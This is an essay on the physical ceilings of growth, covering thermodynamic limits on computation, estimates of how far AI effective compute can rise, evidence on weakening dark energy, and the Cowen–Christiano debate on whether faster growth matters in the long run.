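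The cosmic background radiation, which fills space at about 3 K, sets the lowest useful temperature. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) estimates that a huge sphere nearly that cold could perform 10⁴⁹ logical operations a second. These are operations on single bits, so if ten of them equal one of the arithmetic operations in the table, the sphere could perform 10⁴⁸ arithmetic operations a second. That is a hundred times as many as at room temperature, but it would require a hundred million times the surface area.

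Until the swarm catches all the sunlight, its builders would get more computation from hot collectors close to the Sun. A panel at distance r catches light in proportion to 1/r², and its temperature is proportional to 1/√r, so the computation it can power is proportional to r^(−3/2). Halving the distance therefore lets it do 2.8 times as much computation. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) also finds that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, hot sphere, and that there is little or no advantage in a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells in which each shell runs on heat from the one inside it.

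### Waiting for a colder universe

The background radiation cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have fallen below a permanent minimum of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and a joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as now. A civilization that used its energy early would therefore give up nearly all the computation that energy could support. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilizations might gather resources and go dormant until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, the hot-weather version of hibernation, and offer it as a reason nobody has seen aliens. By their estimate, converting the Earth's mass into energy at that time would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe would now.

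Waiting for the universe to cool before computing would lose little energy as starlight, since a star radiates less than a thousandth of its mass over its lifetime. But waiting until it reaches 10⁻³⁰ K would be of little use, because even a civilization as large as a supercluster of galaxies would then need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, because quantum effects rather than heat would limit reliability below that. The universe will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and the same energy could then erase about 300 million times as many bits as at today's 3 K.

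Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that the entropy from erasing bits does not have to go into the background radiation. The universe is full of things at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the cold body. It can continue until the two temperatures are equal, by which point it has erased

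(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

bits, where S is the combined entropy of the two bodies at the start and S_max is their entropy at the end. The formula contains neither the date nor the temperature of the background.

A civilization that works this way loses nothing by starting now. Waiting helps only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and evened out every temperature difference within it. After that, it can exploit only the temperature difference between its matter and the background radiation, and that difference grows as the background cools. It could delay even this stage by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large empty container and using that as another cold body.

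The rebuttal seems right in principle. It follows directly from the second law of thermodynamics, and Sandberg confirmed that the critics had summarized his argument fairly. The critics warn that their model is crude and leaves out much of how an expanding universe behaves. They also conclude that a cooling universe gives a civilization an extra reason to take control of as much matter as it can, which is nearly the opposite of lying dormant.

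### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer loses information. Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that Landauer showed operations that can run backwards need not release kT ln 2 of heat, although John von Neumann had guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must. NOT is reversible because it just swaps 0 and 1, but AND loses information because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

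A Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping the inputs. It takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which stay unchanged. Running the gate again restores the starting values.

Charles Bennett, who co-wrote the rebuttal, showed in 1973 that any computation can be done reversibly. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then retraces its steps until everything except the copy is back where it started. It only has to erase data to prepare the input and the blank memory. This method takes about twice as many steps and needs enough memory to hold all the intermediate results.

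Reversible computers also have to run slowly to save energy. In the most realistic models, according to Bennett and colleagues, driving the computation forward causes a kind of friction, and an operation that takes τ seconds releases heat in proportion to 1/τ. If the heat is c/τ and there are N devices, their total power use is P = Nc/τ², and together they perform

N/τ = √(NP/c)

operations a second. On a fixed power supply, a hundred times as many devices, each running ten times more slowly, would do ten times as much computing (arithmetic). Beyond a certain point, a civilization would be short of matter for computers rather than energy to run them.

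Errors set another limit. Heat occasionally flips a bit that should have stayed put, and correcting the mistake means erasing the wrong value. If one operation in a billion goes wrong, the computer can do at most about a billion operations for each bit it erases. The chance of a flip falls as e^(−B/kT), where B is the energy barrier holding the bit in place, so Sandberg and colleagues expect error rates to be very low with heavy, cold memory. But if errors occur at a steady rate over time, slower operations suffer more of them. The cost per operation is then

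a/τ + bτ,

where a measures friction and b measures errors. It is lowest when τ = √(a/b), and slowing down further wastes energy.

Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible electronic circuits that release considerably less heat than ordinary ones. Nobody knows how far large machines could go beyond the Landauer limit, so 10⁴⁶ operations a second is a ceiling only for ordinary computing.

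### One kilogram at the limit

Quantum mechanics sets a much higher limit on speed. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that uses all its mass as energy, and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is about 4,000 times the number of bits that the Sun's entire power output could erase each second at room temperature.

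Heat would limit the computer long before quantum mechanics did. The laptop's memory would be a plasma at 590 million K, and even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. Lloyd estimates that ordinary solid matter could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off more than 150 times as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight (arithmetic).

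The Bekenstein bound matters even less. It would allow about 10⁴² bits in one kilogram of matter with a volume of one litre. Lloyd's plasma would hold only 2 × 10³¹ bits, and storing one bit on every atom in a kilogram of ordinary matter would give about 10²⁵.

### How much room AI has to improve

Better software also lets AI achieve more with the same chips. Researchers combine all these gains into a measure called effective compute, the amount of computing that would give the same results with today's software. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it could grow by about 32 orders of magnitude: 12 from software, 6 from chips, 5 from energy on Earth and 9 from the rest of the Sun's output.

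They get the figure for software by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up and learning. They expected OpenAI to train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ operations, which would make it 100,000 times (five orders of magnitude) less efficient. The other seven orders of magnitude are the midpoint of a range from 4 to 10 for how much better than a brain a learner could be. There is room for improvement because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is of poor quality, and evolution had to work within the limits of biology.

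That range comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and is little more than a collection of guesses. To get it, Davidson asked various people how much improvement they thought possible and had others review the answers. He later agreed with a critic that the uncertainty should be much wider.

The figure for GPT-6 is out of date. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives 10²⁹ operations, about 5,000 times what GPT-4 used, as the low end of what chip supply might allow in 2030. The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If the model used roughly that much, the gap between AI and human learning is 3.5 orders of magnitude instead of five.

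Davidson and colleagues' energy figures are too low for estimating what the whole Sun could power. They started with AI using 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and let that share rise a hundredfold, so AI never gets more than 30 per cent. They also rounded down more than once. The IEA's figure for data centres in 2025 equals an average of 55 gigawatts, of which AI might account for 10. Increasing those 10 gigawatts by fourteen orders of magnitude would take less than 1 per cent of the Sun's output.

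| Source of growth | Davidson and colleagues | Updated, with AI using all the energy (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 10.5 |
| Chips, up to the Landauer limit | 6 | 6.5 |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | 6.8 |
| The rest of the Sun's output | 9 | 9.8 |
| Total orders of magnitude | 32 | 33.6 |

The changes nearly cancel out. They are also much smaller than the uncertainty about software, where the original range was 9 to 15.

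Each step from one numbered GPT model to the next has taken roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). If that pattern continued, the full increase of 32 orders of magnitude would be worth 10 or 11 such steps, rather than making AI 10³² times as capable.

### Software could stop improving first

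Growth would reach these ceilings at different times. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, and improvements made after training can take much less time. Making as many AI chips as already exist takes about a year, and building a new chip factory takes several. AI companies can also automate software research using data on their own staff's work, whereas making chips involves physical jobs all along the supply chain. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect AI to take over software research first, chip design next and chip production last.

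Software can improve by 12 orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings, before it reaches its limit. AI software has recently become about three times as efficient each year, a pace that would reach the limit in 25 years. If each three-month training run brought a tenfold improvement, software would get there in three years. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute might conceivably double every day, in which case software alone could reach its limit in six weeks. Even if energy use doubled every year, it would take 44 years to match the Sun's output.

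Software could also stall well below its physical limit, because improvements get harder to find. Suppose that every doubling of the total research effort so far produces n doublings in software efficiency, and that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling in efficiency then doubles the speed of research, but the next one needs more of it and takes

2^(1/n − 1)

times as long as the one before. Davidson and colleagues put n at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, and all 40 take only about nine times as long as the first. At 0.4, each takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes over 10,000 times as long as the first (arithmetic).

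They think it about equally likely that software progress would speed up or slow down once AI did all the research. They put the chance of acceleration at 80 per cent for chip production, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories. In one scenario they find fairly plausible, software improves a thousandfold very quickly and then slows. Most further progress would then depend on new chips and power plants, so AI could be far better than people at research for years before industry came close to using the Sun's output.

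## Whether unknown physics could remove the limits

All of these ceilings rely on physics as people understand it in 2026. If AIs became far better than people at research before industry ran short of energy, they might make discoveries that changed the ceilings. There is certainly more physics to find. Nobody knows what dark matter is, though the universe contains about five times as much of it as ordinary matter, and nobody has a tested theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. Scientists have also announced firm limits that turned out to be wrong.

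### Kelvin's Sun

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated how long the Sun could have been shining. The largest energy source he knew of was gravity, because matter gives off heat as it falls together. For a star of mass M and radius R, this energy is roughly GM²/R, where G is the gravitational constant. Dividing by the Sun's output, L, gives

t ≈ GM² / (RL) ≈ 30 million years.

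Allowing for large errors, Kelvin thought the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years and almost certainly for less than 500 million. He expected it to fail within some millions of years, "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation."

The Sun did have such a source. It fuses hydrogen into helium, which turns 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass into energy, enough to keep it shining for about 10 billion years. Kelvin's arithmetic was sound, but he didn't know about fusion. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made a similar mistake in 1933 when he dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", nine years before the first nuclear reactor ran.

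Other limits have survived serious challenges. In the 1920s physicists found that energy seemed to go missing when some atomic nuclei emitted electrons, and Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy. Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carried the energy away, and experimenters detected it in 1956. In 2011 a badly connected cable made neutrinos appear to travel from Switzerland to Italy slightly faster than light.

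Kelvin and Rutherford judged what was possible by the methods they knew. Energy conservation and the speed-of-light limit apply to every process, including ones nobody has discovered, so limits based on them are much less likely to be overturned. We can't use the two men's mistakes to estimate how often declared limits fail, because people remember the spectacular failures.

### How secure each ceiling is

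| Ceiling | What it depends on | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Building speed, rare elements, CMOS chips | Present engineering | Better designs and substitutes |
| Fuel on Earth | A list of known fuels | A new fuel |
| Waste heat on Earth | Energy conservation and the laws of radiation | A new way to get rid of heat |
| The Sun's whole output | The Sun's measured brightness | A different energy source |
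| Landauer limit | The second law of thermodynamics | Reversible computing, which avoids it |
| Growth no faster than the cube of time | The speed of light | Faster-than-light travel or new universes |
| Size of the reachable universe | Constant dark energy | Dark energy that weakens |

The fuel ceiling that Nachtrieb and Smith calculate is the limit most like Kelvin's. Seawater contains over 3,000 times as much ordinary hydrogen as deuterium by weight, and a future reactor might be able to fuse it. But a new fuel would not help on Earth, because waste heat would become a problem long before the deuterium ran out.

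A new energy source could help in space, but less than one might expect. If engineers learned to turn any matter entirely into energy, an economy that doubled its energy use every year would consume a mass equal to the Sun's in 87 years, by the formula for exhausting a stock of fuel. All the ordinary matter in the observable universe, about 10⁵³ kilograms, would last 163 years, even if the economy could collect it instantly (arithmetic). Learning to use dark matter as well would add less than three doublings. Kelvin's estimate was too low by a factor of about 300. If an estimated ceiling were too low by the same factor, the true ceiling would be only about eight doublings higher. New physics could remove the ceiling only by providing resources that kept growing exponentially.

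### Is dark energy weakening?

Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up, and it makes up about 70 per cent of the universe's energy. Two teams discovered this acceleration in 1998 by observing exploding stars called supernovae (Quanta Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026). The standard theory treats dark energy as a cosmological constant, meaning that each cubic metre of space always contains the same amount of it. Recent measurements suggest that this amount may be falling.

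The main evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light years. DESI measures how large this distance appears at different points in cosmic history, which shows how fast the universe was expanding. Cosmologists describe the result with w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, and let it change over time:

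w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. A cosmological constant has w = −1 at all times. If w is above −1, dark energy thins out as space expands.

In *DESI DR2 Results II*, Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) combined three years of DESI data on more than 14 million galaxies and quasars with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Dark energy that changes over time fitted these data better than constant dark energy, at a significance of 3.1σ. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually claim a discovery at 5σ, which chance would produce about once in 1.7 million tries.

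Adding supernovae gave a significance between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on which of three collections the team used. Critics suspected an error in how astronomers compare the brightness of nearby and distant supernovae. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) reply in *Supernovae Unite* that better modelling and allowances for faint supernovae that surveys miss explain most of the difference. They also report that reanalysis changed the results for all three collections. The strongest result fell from 4.2σ to 3.2σ, even though the supernova measurements alone had barely changed.

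| Measurements combined | Evidence against constant dark energy |
|---|---|
| DESI's first year, microwave background and supernovae (2024) | 2.5σ to 3.9σ |
| DESI's first three years and microwave background (2025) | 3.1σ |
| The same, with each of three supernova collections | 2.8σ, 3.8σ and 4.2σ |
| The same, after reanalysis of the supernovae | 3.2σ, 3.4σ and 3.2σ |
| Dark Energy Survey alone (2026) | 2.2σ |
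| Dark Energy Survey, DESI and microwave background (2026) | 3.0σ |
| The same, without supernovae | 2.6σ |
| Merged supernova collection, DESI and microwave background (September 2026) | 3.3σ |

*Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project in Chile, and describes the overall preference for changing dark energy as weak. The last row comes from Camilleri and colleagues, who merged two of the supernova collections. Their Bayesian test, which penalises a theory for having extra adjustable numbers, favoured changing dark energy only weakly.

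The three collections now agree better than before, which makes a large error in any one of them less likely. But the strongest evidence that dark energy is weakening has also become less impressive since 2025. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected, according to Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026). The astrophysicist Kev Abazajian says the statistical significance is still too low and independent confirmation is needed, according to tportal's *Najveća 3D mapa svemira bi mogla slomiti modernu kozmologiju*.

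The best fit is also hard to explain physically. Camilleri and colleagues find w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60, which would mean that dark energy grew denser until about 3.5 billion years ago and has since thinned by 5 per cent (arithmetic). Abbott and colleagues note that the simplest theories of changing dark energy cannot produce this reversal. Explaining it would take something more complicated, such as a force between dark energy and dark matter or a change to the law of gravity. The cosmological constant is hard to explain too, since simple estimates from quantum theory give a value many orders of magnitude too large.

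DESI has mapped over 47 million galaxies and quasars, and the full analysis is expected in 2027, according to volny.centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*. The data needed for the first cosmological tests from the European space telescope Euclid will be released in June 2027, according to Aussel (2026), in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*.

### What weaker dark energy would change

Light leaving the Earth now can only ever reach galaxies whose present distance is less than

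D = c ∫ dt / a(t),

where c is the speed of light and the integral runs from today into the endless future. If dark energy is constant, a(t) eventually grows exponentially and the integral has a finite total. D is then about 17 billion light years, which covers only 5 per cent of the observable universe. If dark energy faded away and a(t) grew only as t^(2/3), the integral would increase without limit, and light could eventually reach every galaxy.

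If the best fit continued to hold, the acceleration would stop in roughly 10 billion years (arithmetic). But cosmologists chose the formula to describe the past, and it gives absurd values when extended far enough. Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and end in a "Big Crunch", which would give civilization less time rather than more room.

Exponential growth could not continue even if an unlimited number of galaxies were reachable. An economy growing at 15 per cent a year would have to expand faster than light once it reached only 20 light years from the Sun, and dark energy has no noticeable effect at that distance. Weaker dark energy would therefore barely prolong fast growth, but it could eventually give a surviving civilization far more resources.

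### New universes, vacuum energy and warp drives

**New universes.** Some theories of the early universe suggest that a tiny region of space, prepared in the right way, could inflate into a new universe. If each new universe could produce others, their number might grow exponentially without anyone travelling. The physicists Edward Farhi and Alan Guth showed in 1987 that, if quantum effects are ignored, such a region would have to start from a singularity, a point of infinite density, which nobody knows how to create. Later work suggested that quantum effects might allow a universe to form without a singularity, but with a minute probability. The new universe would also separate from ours and look like a small black hole from outside. Nothing could come back from it, so it would not raise the limits on our economy, although its inhabitants' lives might still matter.

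**Energy from the vacuum.** If dark energy is the energy of empty space, a volume the size of the Earth contains about 6 × 10¹¹ joules, enough to meet world energy demand for 0.03 seconds (arithmetic). Extracting it looks impossible, because an engine needs a lower-energy state to move to, and the vacuum is normally assumed to be the lowest. Two metal plates placed very close together in a vacuum attract each other, which can supply a little energy once, but pulling them apart again takes at least as much. If our vacuum is not the lowest state, it could decay into a lower one and release energy, but the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

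**Faster-than-light travel.** In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre found a solution to Einstein's equations in which space contracts in front of a ship and expands behind it, carrying the ship faster than light. This would require negative energy, which physicists know only in tiny amounts. An early estimate put the quantity needed above the mass of the visible universe, though later designs need much less. Relativity also implies that a ship able to travel faster than light in any direction could return before it left, which many physicists take as a sign that such travel is impossible. Speed alone would not allow endless growth, because even instant access to all the matter in the observable universe would allow only 163 years of annual doublings, as the calculation above shows.

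### David Deutsch's case for unbounded progress

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more general reason for doubt in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, provided they know how. Since nobody can predict a future scientific discovery without already having made it, he thinks forecasts that progress will run out are prophecy rather than science. He suggests that a distant civilization might be able to use dark energy to keep creating knowledge forever.

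This is a strong argument against limits like Kelvin's, which assumed that no important source was missing. It is much weaker against the speed of light, because Deutsch accepts that the laws of nature set limits. Knowledge could also grow forever without the economy growing forever. If each discovery were worth half as much as the one before, an endless series of them would be worth only twice as much as the first. And if future science is unpredictable, we can't predict that it will remove the limits.

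### A small chance of endless growth

None of these escapes seems likely, but if we multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, even a tiny chance of endless growth may dominate the calculation. *Assumptions about the far future and cause priority*, a research mathematician's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explores this with three imaginary donors, Alice, Bob and Clara, who have 0.1 per cent of world GDP to spend. All three believe that there is a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying in 100 years' time, and that otherwise life will last 100 billion years. They can either raise the value that the world produces by 1 per cent immediately, or cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 9.9 per cent.

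Alice expects value to grow at a steady rate until the end. A 1 per cent increase now therefore means 1 per cent more at every later date, so the total also rises by 1 per cent. Cutting the risk raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.901, which adds only about 0.1 per cent, so she chooses growth.

Bob expects rapid progress until people have found the best way to arrange matter. After that, value can grow only as fast as civilization spreads through space, which the essay treats as a plateau. If value is growing at 3 per cent a year, a 1 per cent boost to value brings the plateau forward by four months. That is about three parts in a trillion of 100 billion years. Cutting the risk adds 300 million times as much value (arithmetic), so he chooses safety.

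Clara gives each view a 50 per cent chance. At first she sides with Bob, because his civilization gets rich so quickly that she expects far more value from his future. But suppose Alice claims only that growth will never fall below 3 per cent a year. She can then accept everything Bob predicts until his growth rate drops below 3 per cent, and predict 3 per cent growth from then on. Her future is now always worth more than his. After 100 billion years, 3 per cent growth multiplies value by a number with about 1.3 billion digits (arithmetic). Bob's view would affect Clara's calculation only if she considered Alice's almost infinitely improbable, and nobody can be that sure about undiscovered physics. By this calculation, Clara should therefore spend everything on growth.

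The essay presents this as a reason to distrust the method, which in effect picks whichever theory is most optimistic. It raises the question of what a strict follower of the method would do about Nick Bostrom's speculation about "an exponential cascade of baby-universes" full of happy inhabitants. Maximising expected value makes most sense when luck averages out over many separate bets, but there is only one long-term future. The essay suggests that Clara might instead divide her money in proportion to how likely she finds each view. Half would then go to growth, or a billionth if she gave endless growth a one-in-a-billion chance.

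Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, a name the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In a 2009 dialogue by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. No rule handles such cases neatly. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any consistent rule that refuses these bets must sometimes turn down a vastly larger prize because the chance of winning it is slightly lower.

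Tiny probabilities also make the advice unstable. If hurrying has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to endless growth, it may have a similar chance of preventing that growth, perhaps through an experiment that goes wrong. The decision would then depend on which of two unknowable probabilities was larger.

Even if endless growth is possible, Clara should not necessarily pay for growth. Extinction would end that growth, so safety matters on Alice's view too. Alice prefers growth only because it does more good per dollar on the essay's numbers. One reader suggested that spending 3 billion dollars on AI safety might cut the risk of extinction by a full percentage point. The donors have about 80 billion dollars, so on that estimate safety would do roughly 30 times as much good per dollar as growth, even on Alice's view. Another reader doubted that a boost to growth today would still matter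 in billions of years. Faster growth now might let people launch the first interstellar probes slightly sooner, but it would not make the probes better.

Humanity would also have to survive long enough to discover any new physics. According to one reply to the essay, many of the dangers come from what people do, including building AI, so faster progress could increase them. If speeding up AI research brought all later growth forward by a year, Alice would count this as a 3 per cent gain at 3 per cent growth, but a 2.6-point rise in the risk of extinction would be enough to cancel it (arithmetic).

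## Cowen's case for growth and Christiano's reply

Alice paid for growth because she thought it would never stop. The economist Tyler Cowen gives growth nearly as much weight, although he expects civilization to last only a few more centuries. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he argues that societies should aim above all for sustainable economic growth, so long as they respect basic human rights. Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, explained in two earlier essays why arguments of this kind fail for anyone who cares about the very long run. He was answering a common view rather than Cowen's book, which came out four years after the second essay.

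### Why growth outweighs almost everything

Nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have no agreed way to add up the gains and losses. Cowen looks for a case where adding them up is easy. He thinks almost anyone would be better off in a much richer society, for example in today's Denmark rather than the Denmark of 1930. If so, choices that lead to a much richer society are good ones. He counts things like leisure and a healthy environment as wealth, along with GDP.

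Small differences in growth become large differences in wealth if they last. In *About this Issue*, a debate about the book on the website Cato Unbound, Cowen notes that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended up with Mexico's standard of living. Two extra points a year triple income in 55.5 years. He compares a healthy economy to the economist Frank Knight's imaginary Crusonia plant, which keeps growing and seeding itself for ever, and so must eventually be worth more than any plant that dies.

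The comparison works only if gains persist. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), an episode of Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler, Cowen argues that most new ideas don't disappear. He mentions a study suggesting that how well a region was doing in the year 500 helps predict how well it is doing now. Even so, he thinks the weakest point of his book is the possibility that progress always slips back.

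Cowen's argument also requires distant gains to count in full. He accepts that a company should discount money it will receive in 30 years, but in *The Case for the Longer Term* (2019) he rejects discounting people's well-being in the same way. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, a sum equal to the world's present annual output, received 520 years from now, would be worth about five cents today (arithmetic). Cowen also imagines astronauts who fly at close to the speed of light and return in the distant future, having hardly aged. Discounting their well-being would mean caring less about their safety the faster they flew, which would be absurd.

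If gains persist and future welfare isn't discounted, a slightly higher growth rate will eventually outweigh almost any benefit that doesn't compound. Cowen recommends only sustainable growth, not a boom that ends in disaster.

### Six or seven hundred years

In a lecture at Stanford, Cowen guessed that advanced civilization would last about another 600 or 700 years. In *Tyler Cowen*, a 2020 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he remembered the figure as 700 or 800 and described it as half joking and half serious. He based the estimate on the risk of war. A major war is unlikely in any one year, but he thinks one will happen eventually, and he worries about a time when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000.

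The guess matters a great deal because Cowen's argument works only if the time horizon is neither too short nor too long. Growth would have no time to compound if civilization were about to end, and it would hardly matter compared with survival if civilization could last for millions of years. At a Foresight Institute seminar, Cowen accepted that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long timescales and said his model was for people who have shorter ones in mind.

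Faster growth looks very valuable over 650 years. If the economy grew at 3 per cent a year instead of 2, it would be about 570 times as large at the end, and total output over the period would be roughly 400 times as large (arithmetic).

Some of Cowen's other beliefs are hard to reconcile with centuries of compound growth. He is not what he calls a "space optimist", and he expects people to have little more than the Earth to work with. Waste heat would end growth in energy use well before 650 years were up, so output would have to keep growing for centuries without using more energy. Cowen also told Wiblin that technology might make human life twice as good and quite a bit longer, but probably not a hundred times better. If so, most of the 400-fold gain in output would not increase welfare unless many more people shared it. He does expect growth to depend on the number of people once they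 can make themselves happier by altering their brains, but he guesses that the Earth's population will average only 10 billion.

Wiblin asked whether value would level off once people had found the best use for all the matter they could reach. Cowen said the world would end first.

That is hard to reconcile with his estimate, in the same interview, of at least a 10 per cent chance that civilization will fall back into violent poverty within 1,000 years. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 per cent chance over 1,000 years implies that civilization will last about 9,500 years on average. An average of 650 years would imply a 79 per cent chance of collapse within 1,000 years.

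The average matters more than the most likely figure because Cowen himself reasons with expected values. He says that even if history had a 37 per cent chance of going backwards, the chance of progress would still dominate the calculation. By the same reasoning, a 1 per cent chance that civilization lasts a million years adds 10,000 years to its expected length, far more than 650. Cowen dislikes such arguments because they remind him of Pascal's wager and imply that nothing on Earth matters very much. That is a good reason to ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance but a poor reason to ignore a 1 per cent chance, which is about as likely as many risks that people insure against.

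Wiblin pointed out that a high risk of war is also a reason to try to prevent it. Halving the yearly risk would double civilization's expected lifespan. Cowen regards nuclear weapons as the most important issue, but he doesn't know what most people could do about them, whereas he thinks most people can do plenty for growth. His argument therefore depends on the risk being hard to reduce as well as high.

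### Getting there sooner

In *How useful is “Progress”?*, Christiano (2013) argues that speeding up progress gets people to the same destination sooner, which does not make the world much better unless they are in a hurry.

In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) explains why past experience is a poor guide here. Better technology improves people's lives in the year they have it and helps them develop better technology for the next year, so progress in 1800 still benefited people in 1900. Once technology is about as good as it can get, people in that "saturated" world will live equally well however quickly their ancestors made progress.

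He imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The following century would be much more pleasant for everyone living through it. After that, history would take the same course, a hundred years earlier.

Christiano relies on Hanson's argument about atoms to show that progress must slow down. If the economy grew at even 1 per cent of its present rate for 1 per cent of the Sun's remaining lifetime, it would reach more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ times its present size (arithmetic).

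The timing of asteroid strikes and supervolcano eruptions doesn't depend on technology, so faster progress could help people prepare in time. Christiano replies that humanity itself creates nearly all the problems that could permanently change its future, and that faster progress brings those forward too. When a reader added contact with aliens to the list of outside risks, Christiano estimated their total at less than 0.01 per cent a year. The reader answered that 0.01 per cent a year comes to 10 per cent over 1,000 years. That is true, but reaching safety one year earlier avoids only one year of the risk.

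In *Beware brittle arguments*, Christiano (2013) had warned against clever arguments that a generally good trend, such as economic growth, is bad. Such arguments tend to depend on several uncertain claims and focus on one drawback. His argument about progress is more robust than most of these because it claims only that growth matters little in the very long run. But it assumes that civilization has a fair chance of lasting far longer than growth can, and that people in the distant future count about as much as people today.

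Christiano calls this a painful disagreement, because he thinks most people underestimate what growth does for them. He agrees that the usual case for progress is correct, and even decisive, for anyone concerned only with the next 100 years, or perhaps the next 500. Cowen's horizon is 600 or 700 years. So they agree about most of what growth can do, and disagree mainly about how much future there is after the period of growth.

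A later version of Christiano's argument starts from the prediction that growth will explode this century. An extra billion dollars of output today might grow into an extra trillion by 2045. The economy would then reach its physical limits slightly sooner, and for a short time the difference would be enormous. From about 2047, the world would look the same as it would have without the extra billion. One critic objected that this conclusion doesn't depend on an explosion, since almost any growth rate reaches the limits early in a future lasting billions of years. That is right, but an explosion greatly reduces how many years sooner anyone could make the economy reach those limits.

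### How many years faster growth saves

Supporters of growth sometimes reject the whole idea of arriving a few years early. When Max Daniel (2021), in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, compared longtermists with people who study how to speed up progress, one of the latter replied that what matters is the growth rate, which has nothing to do with a fixed number of years. If growth has a ceiling, though, a higher rate does amount to a number of years. The time to reach the ceiling is t = k/r, and differentiating this shows that a small increase Δr in the growth rate saves about

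(k / r²) × Δr

years. Doubling r therefore makes the same small increase worth only a quarter as much time. For larger increases, the exact saving is k/r − k/(r + Δr). The table uses the exact version for the Sun's whole output, where k is 30.6 (arithmetic).

| Growth rate | Time to reach the Sun's output | Saved by one extra percentage point | Saved by growing a tenth faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent a year | 1,530 years | 510 years | 139 years |
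| 15 per cent a year | 204 years | 13 years | 19 years |
| One doubling a year | 44 years | under 8 months | 4 years |
| One doubling a month | 3 years 8 months | under 2 days | 4 months |

An extra percentage point is a much bigger change to a slow-growing economy than to a fast-growing one. It raises a 2 per cent growth rate by half, but a rate of one doubling a year by only about 1.4 per cent. The last column allows for this, so it is probably a fairer guide to what the same effort could achieve. Even in that column, the saving falls from 139 years to four.

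All these figures assume that energy use grows at a constant rate throughout, and that the increase in the rate lasts just as long. Starting from 2 per cent growth, saving 510 years would require sustaining an extra percentage point of growth for more than a thousand years, which no policy has done. An extra point for ten years would leave the economy about 10 per cent larger, which at 2 per cent growth puts it five years ahead.

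If growth later takes off, the size of that five-year lead will depend on what triggers the takeoff. If the trigger is technology reaching a certain level, the takeoff begins five years earlier. If it begins on a date that growth does not affect, the economy enters it 10 per cent larger, which is a lead of about seven weeks once output is doubling every year (arithmetic). The actual lead would presumably fall between the two, because a richer world can afford more chips and researchers, but more money cannot speed up some discoveries.

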